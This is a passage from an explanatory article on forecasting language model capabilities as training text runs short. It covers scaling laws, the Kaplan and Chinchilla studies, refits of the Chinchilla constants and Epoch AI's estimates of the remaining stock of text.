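# Forecasting Language Model Capabilities as Training Data Runs Short: Fitted Scaling Laws and Theories of Learning

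## What is being forecast, and two ways to forecast it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining) and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). A big training run uses so much computing power that developers want to know before they start how capable the model will be. They can partly predict this because the model's error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the model, the training text and the compute grow. These curves are called scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports them for models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters.

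Most forecasters train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the model size they want to forecast. Some theorists try to derive the curve, or part of it, from assumptions about text and how models learn from it. The most common fitted curve, the Chinchilla law, assumes that the model never trains on the same text twice. That assumption is getting harder to meet because compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues argue in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026).

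### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token averages about three-quarters of a word in English, so a billion tokens is about 750 million words. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For example, after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a decent model gives "blue" a far higher probability than "refrigerator" (example from Jurafsky and Martin's *N-gram Language Models*, 2026).

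The loss compares these probabilities with the actual text. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This penalty is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over a long stretch of text, measured in nats.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, and the loss is their mean, 1.39 nats. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, which here is 4. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describes perplexity as a kind of branching factor, so the model's average uncertainty here is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A single low probability can raise the loss a lot. If the last token had received 1/100 instead of 1/4, the loss would be 2.19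 and the perplexity about 9.

The text has to be new to the model, because a model trained on the test sentences gives them misleadingly high probabilities. Losses per token are also not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, a problem that *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* addresses. Suppose two models each incur a total penalty of 100 nats on the same page. If one splits the page into 50 tokens and the other into 40, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5 and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, although they predicted the page equally well.

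### Compute, epochs and unique text

Kaplan and colleagues estimated training compute, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model processes in training, D. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND for the whole run. A model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, which is small for wide models and short passages. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts the active ones, as in Zhao and Ren's *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026).

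Training compute, 6ND, does not depend on whether the tokens are new or repeated, but the loss generally does. Let U be the number of unique tokens in the training collection. One pass over the collection is an epoch, so training on D tokens takes D/U epochs. The 20 billion tokens above could be 20 billion unique tokens read once, or 5 billion read four times.

### Power laws and their exponents

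Part of the loss will never go away, because text is not fully predictable. Scaling laws write this remainder as a constant E, the irreducible loss, and describe how the rest, the reducible loss, shrinks. When the model is large enough and only the amount of fresh text varies, the usual formula is

L − E = B / D^b

This is a power law. Doubling D multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor wherever one starts, and on a graph with logarithmic scales the reducible loss follows a straight line. The exponent b sets how steep the line is, and modest differences in b have large consequences:

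| | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss left after doubling the data | 93% | 81% |
| Reducible loss left after ten times the data | 79% | 50% |
| Data needed to halve the reducible loss | 1,024 times as much | about 10 times as much |

The last row uses Zhao and Ren's formula, which says that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/b) times as much of any given resource. The total loss falls proportionally less. If the total loss is 2.00 and E is 1.70, doubling the data lowers the total to 1.98 with an exponent of 0.1 and to 1.94 with an exponent of 0.3.

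Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.095 for data, close to the unfavourable column. However, they fitted a formula without a floor, in which the whole loss shrinks as data grows. Subtracting a floor from the same measurements gives a larger exponent, so exponents from the two kinds of formula are not interchangeable.

A power law's exponent describes the curve only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, and the curve is flat. With a great deal of data, the curve flattens again near E.

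### Which resource is the limit

Model size, the amount of text, or compute can limit how far the loss falls, and Kaplan and colleagues found a different exponent for each. The exponent was 0.076 when model size was the limit, with ample text and long training. It was 0.095, as already mentioned, for large models trained on a limited dataset. It was 0.050 when compute was the limit and model size was chosen to make the best use of it.

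*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model too small for its text gains little from more text because it has no room for further patterns, while a model too large for its text has parameters that training barely improves. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a performance penalty.

When compute is the limit, the developer has to divide it between N and D, and the shortfall in each adds to the loss. If the part of the reducible loss due to model size falls with exponent a, and the part due to data with exponent b, the best division gives a compute exponent of ab/(a + b), as Lourie, Cho and colleagues note in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). If a and b are both 0.3, the compute exponent is 0.15. Someone who read 0.15 off a plot of loss against compute and used it to predict the effect of doubling a very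 large model's training text would expect the reducible loss to fall by 10%, when it would fall by 19%.

As text runs out, training becomes limited by data rather than compute. Training is data-constrained when the amount of unique text is fixed and extra compute can go only into a larger model, more epochs or altered data. A forecaster then needs the data exponent, the power that sets how fast loss falls as unique text grows when neither model size nor compute is the limit. The forecaster also needs to estimate how much the extra compute can still improve the model.

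### From resources to a finished model

Few people want a low loss for its own sake. They want a model that can do things, and a forecast of that has three links:

- from resources (N, D and U) to loss;
- from loss to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks;
- from scores before post-training to scores after it.

A method that forecasts one link well can fail on the next. Loss is the most regular of these quantities, and benchmark scores are much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend.

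Loss still carries information about capability. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, builds on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have about equal capabilities, even when their architectures differ, so long as the training data stays the same. This is compatible with the 39%, because two models of equal loss can score alike on a test even if nobody could have predicted the score. The condition about data is a problem here, however, because developers who are short of fresh text turn to filtering and synthetic text. Both change the data, and Lourie and colleagues accept that this breaks the correspondence.

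Performance after post-training is harder to predict from a pretrained model. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took pretrained models from several developers and found only a weak correlation between their accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests and the performance of their instruction-tuned versions on open-ended medical questions. The paper also measured how often the same models, before tuning, gave a good answer a higher probability than a deliberately flawed one. This measure was a much better predictor, and its correlation with the tuned models' scores on a test of complex instructions was 0.91.

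*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives more support for using loss itself as a predictor. Across 36 fine-tuned models, pretraining loss closely tracked the chance that a model would solve a problem within a given number of attempts. In a related comparison, pretraining loss had a rank correlation of −0.92 with the reward that models earned before reinforcement learning, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with higher reward. These were controlled runs, whereas Li and colleagues compared models that differed in much besides their loss, which may explain a good part of the disagreement. Even within a single training run, the usual scores can mislead. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that scores before fine-tuning can appear to level off while scores after a little fine-tuning keep rising, although the two sets of scores came from different benchmarks.

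### Fitting and theory

A fitted scaling law is a formula whose constants come from training runs. The forecaster picks a formula, trains models of several sizes on several amounts of text, finds the constants that best fit the measured losses, and uses the formula to predict the loss of a larger run. Each small run takes little compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that if text grows in proportion to model size, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

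But fitting a law takes many small training runs. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. The small models were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law.

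Fitting also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the last measured point. Even if it does, small errors in the fit grow as the forecast moves further from the data. Lourie and colleagues made independent fits, each from 128 runs, which agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it. Far enough from the data, the forecast loss depends mostly on E, and their estimates of E varied widely.

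The other method derives the curve, or part of it, from a theory of learning, which is a short set of assumptions about the data and the learner. The clearest example is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026). They assume that more training text lets a model use tokens further back, and that the model quickly learns to use whatever lies within that reach. They then calculate the data exponent from two measurable properties of the text: how fast the statistical dependence between two tokens weakens with distance, and how fast the next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows. Without fitting any constants to the loss curves, they get an exponent of 0.185 for a collection of machine-written short stories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles.

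Forecasting from theory takes few training runs, but Cagnetta and colleagues still had to train a model to measure one of the two properties they use. Their formula predicts only the exponent, so forecasting a loss in nats also requires values for B and E from another source. The prediction also depends on the theory's assumptions, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect one of these, quick learning, to fail for shallow networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, judge that no framework can yet robustly predict exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they cite the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress in that direction.

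### The standard of comparison

A curve's close fit to existing results is weak evidence that it will forecast well. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) gives an example from an image-recognition model. When its error rate was plotted against the number of training examples, up to 500 million, curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit the points almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 better predicted the error rate from 1 to 2 billion examples, a range the fit had not used. Halving the reducible error would take about 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24, and under 6 times as much with 0.40.

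Both methods should therefore be tested on predictions outside the range in which the forecaster set the constants. For example, *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted its law only to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 operations. The researchers then trained five more models, the largest with 113 times that compute, and the predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

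However, stating the error as a percentage of the total loss can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example, with a loss of 2.00 and an E of 1.70, a 1% error is 0.02 nats. Doubling the data would reduce the loss by the same amount at an exponent of 0.1, so an error that small could hide the whole effect a developer was trying to predict.

A theory also has a tested range, set by the text measured and the models used to check its premises. In the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues, the useful context reached back a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process passages of 100,000 tokens or more. The experiments do not show whether the same mechanism still governs the loss at that scale.

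## Estimates of how much training text is left

The best-known estimates of how much text developers can still use come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made the first forecast in *Will we run out of data?*, and Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised it under the same title. They now estimate the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (90% confidence interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They forecast that if training sets keep growing as they have, developers will be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval).

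### How Epoch AI counts the text

The count starts from the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. Nobody outside Google can count these directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number from search results. They measured how common each of 100 words is in a large collection of clean web pages, then looked up how many results Google reports for the same words. If a word occurs on 1% of the pages in the collection and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. One weakness is that Google reports about twice as many results to programs as it shows on its website, and the researchers used the larger numbers.

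At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, this makes 510 trillion tokens of raw text. The researchers assume that a quality filter keeps between 10% and 40% of it, and that training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and tripling the result gives about 300 trillion. The 300 trillion is therefore an estimate of effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. The number of unique tokens behind it, U, is between about 50 and 200 trillion, based on the median page count.

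Training sets are growing much faster than this stock. In the 2024 forecast, they grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, whereas Google's index has shown no clear growth for about a decade. Old pages may be vanishing as fast as new ones appear, or Google may be capping the index. The researchers also suspect that their methods miss growth outside the West.

The researchers combined two projections to estimate when training sets would catch up with the stock of text. One extends the historical growth of training sets. The other starts from projected compute and assumes that developers train compute-optimally, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The training set then grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. A model trained on 300 trillion tokens at this ratio would have 15 trillion parameters and, by the 6ND formula, take 2.7 × 10^28 operations.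 The researchers estimate 5 × 10^28 operations, which they expect developers to reach in 2028.

Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining. It wastes some training compute, but the resulting model is smaller and costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer with one compute budget for both purposes, 6ND + 2NI, where I is the number of tokens the model produces for customers. Demand depends on the model's quality and on the price per token, P:

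I = I₀ × (reducible loss)^(−r) × P^(−h)

Overtraining is more profitable when r and h are larger. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. With r = 7 and h = 2, it uses about five times as much text per parameter as a compute-optimal model, and with r = 10 and h = 2.4, about 100 times as much at a training compute of 5 × 10^25. Fivefold overtraining brings the exhaustion date forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025. Nobody has measured r and h for this purpose, so these dates mainly show how much the exhaustion date depends on commercial choices.

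### The forecasting record

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the first version of their forecast, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality English text to run out in 2024, a date that has now passed. Their two projections had medians in early and mid-2024, and both 90% intervals ended in 2025. For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040.

The researchers forecast demand well but underestimated supply. They had put the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens, and in April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion. A year later, Alibaba found 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for raising their estimate of the supply. They had assumed that high-quality data was a roughly even mix of web text and curated material such as books and scientific papers, so the limited supply of curated material limited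 the total. Later work found that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments found that models can train on the same text for several epochs without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

The new estimate of the stock is about thirty times the old one, but the projected exhaustion date moved by only four years, from 2024 to 2028. That is the shift to expect if demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, because training sets then grow thirtyfold in just under four years. For the same reason, the wide interval for the stock matters less than it seems, since increasing the stock from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens delays exhaustion by only a little over two and a half years.

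Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported in April 2024 that Stanford's annual AI Index was still repeating Epoch AI's old forecast that training text would run out within months, although Epoch had already adjusted its predictions and was preparing the new paper.

It is less clear how demand has changed since then. The counts below for 2024 and 2025 come from a table kept by Epoch AI. The 2026 counts come from *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* for GLM-5, *The Gap Closes Again* for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the developer's technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), for the last model.

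| Model | Release | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, faster than the 2024 forecast assumed. If the largest training sets had grown at that rate from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion at about the end of 2026, or in the autumn of 2027 at a factor of 2.4 a year. But none of the 2026 models in the table used more text than Qwen3 did.

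These counts are only roughly comparable. They may include repeated or machine-written text, and Llama 4 also trained on images. Tokenizers also differ. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers its developers compared. Epoch AI's table also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it lists 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day, and a single outlier of that size is probably best left aside. The largest gap in the evidence is that some developers publish no count at all (Tramel, *Synthetic pretraining tracker*), and the biggest training sets may be among those left undisclosed.

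If the growth of training sets has slowed, a shortage of text may not be the cause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and to developers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, a hundredth of what would exhaust the stock of text. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training runs would exhaust the stock in 2028, as forecast, but only if developers use the extra compute for pretraining with proportionately more text.

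### What "running out" can mean

If quality is ignored, text is not close to running out. Qwen3's training set is about 7% of the size of the raw indexed web. Good text is scarcer, but the amount available depends on how strict the filter is. Keeping 40% of the web instead of 10% quadruples the stock and delays its exhaustion by about a year and a half at the forecast's growth rate. The 2022 forecast failed largely because researchers changed their minds about which text was good enough to train on.

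The shortage can already be severe in a single language. *Arkios* (2026), which describes a small English and Nepali model, reports finding only about 4.18 billion unique tokens of public Nepali text, less than 3% of the 150 billion tokens used in training, so the model had to train on the Nepali text many times. The paper predicts that a larger model would improve much more in English than in Nepali.

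Chinese has over a billion speakers but is also scarce on the open web. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites figures from the internet tracker W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, against 49% for English and 5% for Japanese. At 1.3% of Epoch AI's count, Chinese would supply under 7 trillion tokens of raw text, equivalent to about 13 trillion even with the loosest filter and the full allowance for repetition. This crude estimate is too low if the count misses much of the non-Western web, but it suggests that DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens include a great deal of text in other languages or from outside the open web.

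Much Chinese writing exists elsewhere, but Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers, and that publishers are adding bans on AI training. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028. The datasets are meant to cover fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance, so they may help specialised uses more than they increase the supply of ordinary Chinese prose.

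The supply of new text in a particular field can also shrink, even in English. Programmers used to ask more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow. According to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the number fell below 50,000 within two years of ChatGPT's release, as programmers took their questions to AI instead. Models can still train on the old answers, but these go out of date as software changes.

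Finally, a developer may be unable to get permission to use text that exists. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes access to the web as increasingly conditional. QOSHE's *Corporate America's new data gold rush* (2026) reports that Reddit charges millions of dollars for access to its data and that publishers are blocking web crawlers. Google agreed to pay $60 million for Reddit posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles*. A privacy lawyer quoted there warns that training could become impossible under state laws that let companies use personal data only for the purpose people gave it for. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens is adjusted for quality and repetition but not for these restrictions, so the stock a given company can lawfully use may be much smaller.

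### Data outside the count

Some researchers think AI developers are short of access to data, not of data itself. Trask and Strahm list the training sets of well-known models in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, and the largest is 180 terabytes. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that the world has more than 180 zettabytes of digital data, a billion times the size of that training set, and that AI has used less than 0.01% of it. Hospitals, companies and governments hold most of the rest.

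The comparison is weaker than it looks because bytes are a poor measure of text. A minute of video can take up more storage than a long novel. Villalobos and colleagues estimated private text in tokens. Facebook's 3 billion users each write about one post and five comments a month, or roughly 100 trillion tokens in total over ten years. Villalobos and colleagues scaled up from several such platforms by their share of web traffic and added instant messages, which gave about 3,000 trillion tokens of public and private text together, before any filtering. All of it would postpone exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Developers are unlikely to get all of it, because using private messages would violate privacy and competing companies own the platforms. OpenMined's case is stronger for specialised skills, such as medicine, where a modest amount of private data could matter more than its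 size suggests.

Images and video add only about as much data as the raw text of the web, if an image or a second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text, as Villalobos and colleagues assume. The world's images then come to a few hundred trillion tokens and its online video to about 1,000 trillion. The figure of 30 is a rough midpoint between estimates of three tokens and of several hundred, and it does not establish how much a model learns about language from pictures. However, video is much easier to produce in bulk than writing.

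Developers are also buying printed books. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books to escape their own AI slop*, describes a company that offers AI laboratories books printed before 2022, which are free of machine-written text. Orders range from 1,000 to 1 million books. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. At 100,000 words each, a million books hold about 125 billion tokens, or 0.4% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's training set, so developers must want the books for the quality of the text rather than the amount.

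### After the stock is used up

An exhaustion date is the date when training sets would be as large as the stock of text. It does not measure how much capability will be lost. In 2022 Epoch AI's staff projected that high-quality text would run out within two years, but they gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They expected developers to learn to get more from less data.

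In their 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to calculate how loss changes as developers keep enlarging a model while the training set stays fixed at 300 trillion tokens. The loss keeps falling for a while. The eventual gain equals what a hundredfold increase in compute would bring with unlimited text, but getting it takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute. The researchers think this could sustain slowing progress for three to six years before the loss levels off.

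That calculation leaves out better training methods, which Villalobos and colleagues expect to sustain progress. It also extends the law far beyond Chinchilla, the model the law is named after, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 0.5% of the amount in the calculation.

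## Scaling experiments on fresh text

The Chinchilla law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), a DeepMind study of how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. Other researchers have since rechecked the work closely, so it shows both how a scaling study works and what can go wrong in one.

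### From small runs to a large one

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They trained each size on several amounts of text, because otherwise they could not have separated the effects of model size (N) and amount of text (D). No run went through the whole text collection even once, so almost all the tokens were fresh.

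Hoffmann and colleagues then recorded the loss each run reached. That loss depends partly on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The learning rate normally falls over the course of a run, and a model has a higher loss if its run stops long before the rate has finished falling. They therefore matched the learning rate schedule to the number of tokens in each run. Schedules more than 25% too long gave noticeably worse results.

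Next they assumed a formula for the loss, now called the Chinchilla form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to the limited amount of text. The formula adds these terms, so it implies that doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the form's five constants by minimizing the Huber penalty, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a few odd runs do not dominate the fit. The search for the best constants can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so they started it from 4,500 different combinations and kept the best result.

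The constants then give the best use of any compute budget. Since compute is about 6ND, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. That lowers the model-size term by a% and raises the data term by b%, and at the best division the two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The best N therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both grow with the square root of compute.

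Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best division in two ways that do not use the formula. In one, they found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the other, they trained models of many sizes at nine fixed compute budgets and fitted a parabola to find the best size for each budget. The exponent for how N grows with compute was 0.50 by the first method and 0.49 by the second, compared with 0.46 from the formula.

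Finally, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a large model with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods predicted that the best model for that compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a public collection of texts, but it was more likely to have seen some of those texts before because it was trained on four times as much text.

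Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which confirmed the advice to train smaller models on more text. The result was a weaker test of the formula, because a model can beat Gopher without its loss matching the forecast, and the comparison included only two large runs.

### Why the first two studies disagreed

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most additional compute to enlarge the model. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and they concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following them would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text, whereas equal scaling would increase both by a factor of 3.2. Developers mostly enlarged their models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and the larger Gopher were each trained on 300 billion tokens.

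Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules directly at 10^21 operations. They trained a model of 4.7 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's recommendation, and one of 2.8 billion, close to their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mainly on the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their runs. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a run whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less text looks worse than it is. Many of Kaplan's models also had under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly as models grow, so extrapolating from small models gives a different optimum.

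Later work puts less weight on the schedule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), identified other causes:

- how Kaplan and colleagues counted the compute in the model's last layer;
- the length of the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises;
- the tuning of training settings for each model size.

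*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) describes small experiments that reproduced Hoffmann's exponent without lowering the learning rate.

The last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, does not shrink in proportion to the rest of the model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 20 million parameters in Hoffmann's 73-million-parameter model, or 28% of the total, but it makes up only 0.4% of Chinchilla. Leaving it out therefore distorts the parameter counts of small models far more than those of large ones, and a forecaster who extends the resulting trend carries the error forward. Both teams saw smooth power laws, so a smooth fit does not show that the parameters were counted correctly.

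### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known success of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted a power law in compute plus a constant floor to their losses, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training set. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. GPT-4's final loss fell on the predicted curve.

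The report describes the accuracy as high but gives no figure for the error. It also withholds the model's size, its training compute and how OpenAI built the dataset, and the compute axis of the published graph is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1. Outsiders can see that the forecast worked, but they cannot check it or apply the law to another model. (OpenAI also forecast some coding scores.)

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin project announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. The final loss was lower, so the forecast was too high. Marin also released a family of models called Delphi, with a report titled *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. The Delphi model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, cautions that the recipe is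 meant for compute-optimal training.

That caution also applies to GPT-4. A scaling law with compute as its only input describes one training recipe, in which model size and the amount of text grow together according to a rule. It can predict the next model made with that recipe very well without showing how much of the improvement comes from the larger model and how much from more text.

### Two fits to the same experiments

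The Chinchilla form separates the two effects, but the separation is fragile. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce Hoffmann's fit. They recovered the results of 245 runs from a graph in his paper, reading each run's loss to within about 0.01 from the colour of its dot. They excluded five runs with very little text for their model size and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

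Their constants were quite different:

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Hoffmann, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu's refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments in the source file of the Hoffmann team's paper. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann's program also averaged the penalties over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search stopped before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

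The entries below are the values each set of constants gives for Chinchilla itself, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. For example, the published data term is 410.7 divided by (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.163. Each entry is rounded separately.

| | Published | Before rounding | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Due to model size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Due to limited text | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
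| Total loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Gain from doubling the text | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The published constants and the refit differ by only 2% on the total loss, and they agree on how much of it comes from the model's limited size. But the part of the loss that more text could remove is about 0.16 nats with the published constants and 0.08 with the refit. Training the same model on all 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates are available would lower the loss by 0.13 nats according to the published constants and by 0.06 according to the refit. A fit can therefore predict the next run well and still be wrong by a factor of two about how much additional data would reduce the loss.

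This happens because a low floor with a slow decline looks much like a high floor with a fast decline. For a model so large that its size no longer matters, the unrounded constants and the refit both predict a loss of 2.17 at 20 billion tokens, although they put the data term at 0.48 and 0.36 respectively. At 1.4 trillion tokens, they predict 1.84 and 1.89. Forecasters can distinguish the two only with runs on a great deal of text, which they are trying to avoid.

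The refit is better supported because it fits the recovered data much better, but the data exponent, b, is still uncertain. Its standard error of 0.02 assumes that the fit includes the right runs. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, b rose to 0.45 and E to 1.89, which would reduce Chinchilla's data term to about 0.04. There is a good case for excluding these runs, since all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, far from normal practice. Even so, three analyses of one set of experiments have produced data exponents of 0.28, 0.37 and 0.45.

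The advice on dividing compute between parameters and data is more robust. Under the refit, the two sides of the balance condition are almost equal at Chinchilla's size (both about 0.028), so Chinchilla was close to optimal according to its developers' own data. With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, the optimum would have been about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. Under the refit, that model's loss would have been only 0.003 nats above the best possible, because loss changes very little near the optimum. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues altered the analysis in several ways in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) and found that the advice held up. The advice is less precise further from the data, and for runs of 10^26 operations or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

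### How fitting choices change the forecast

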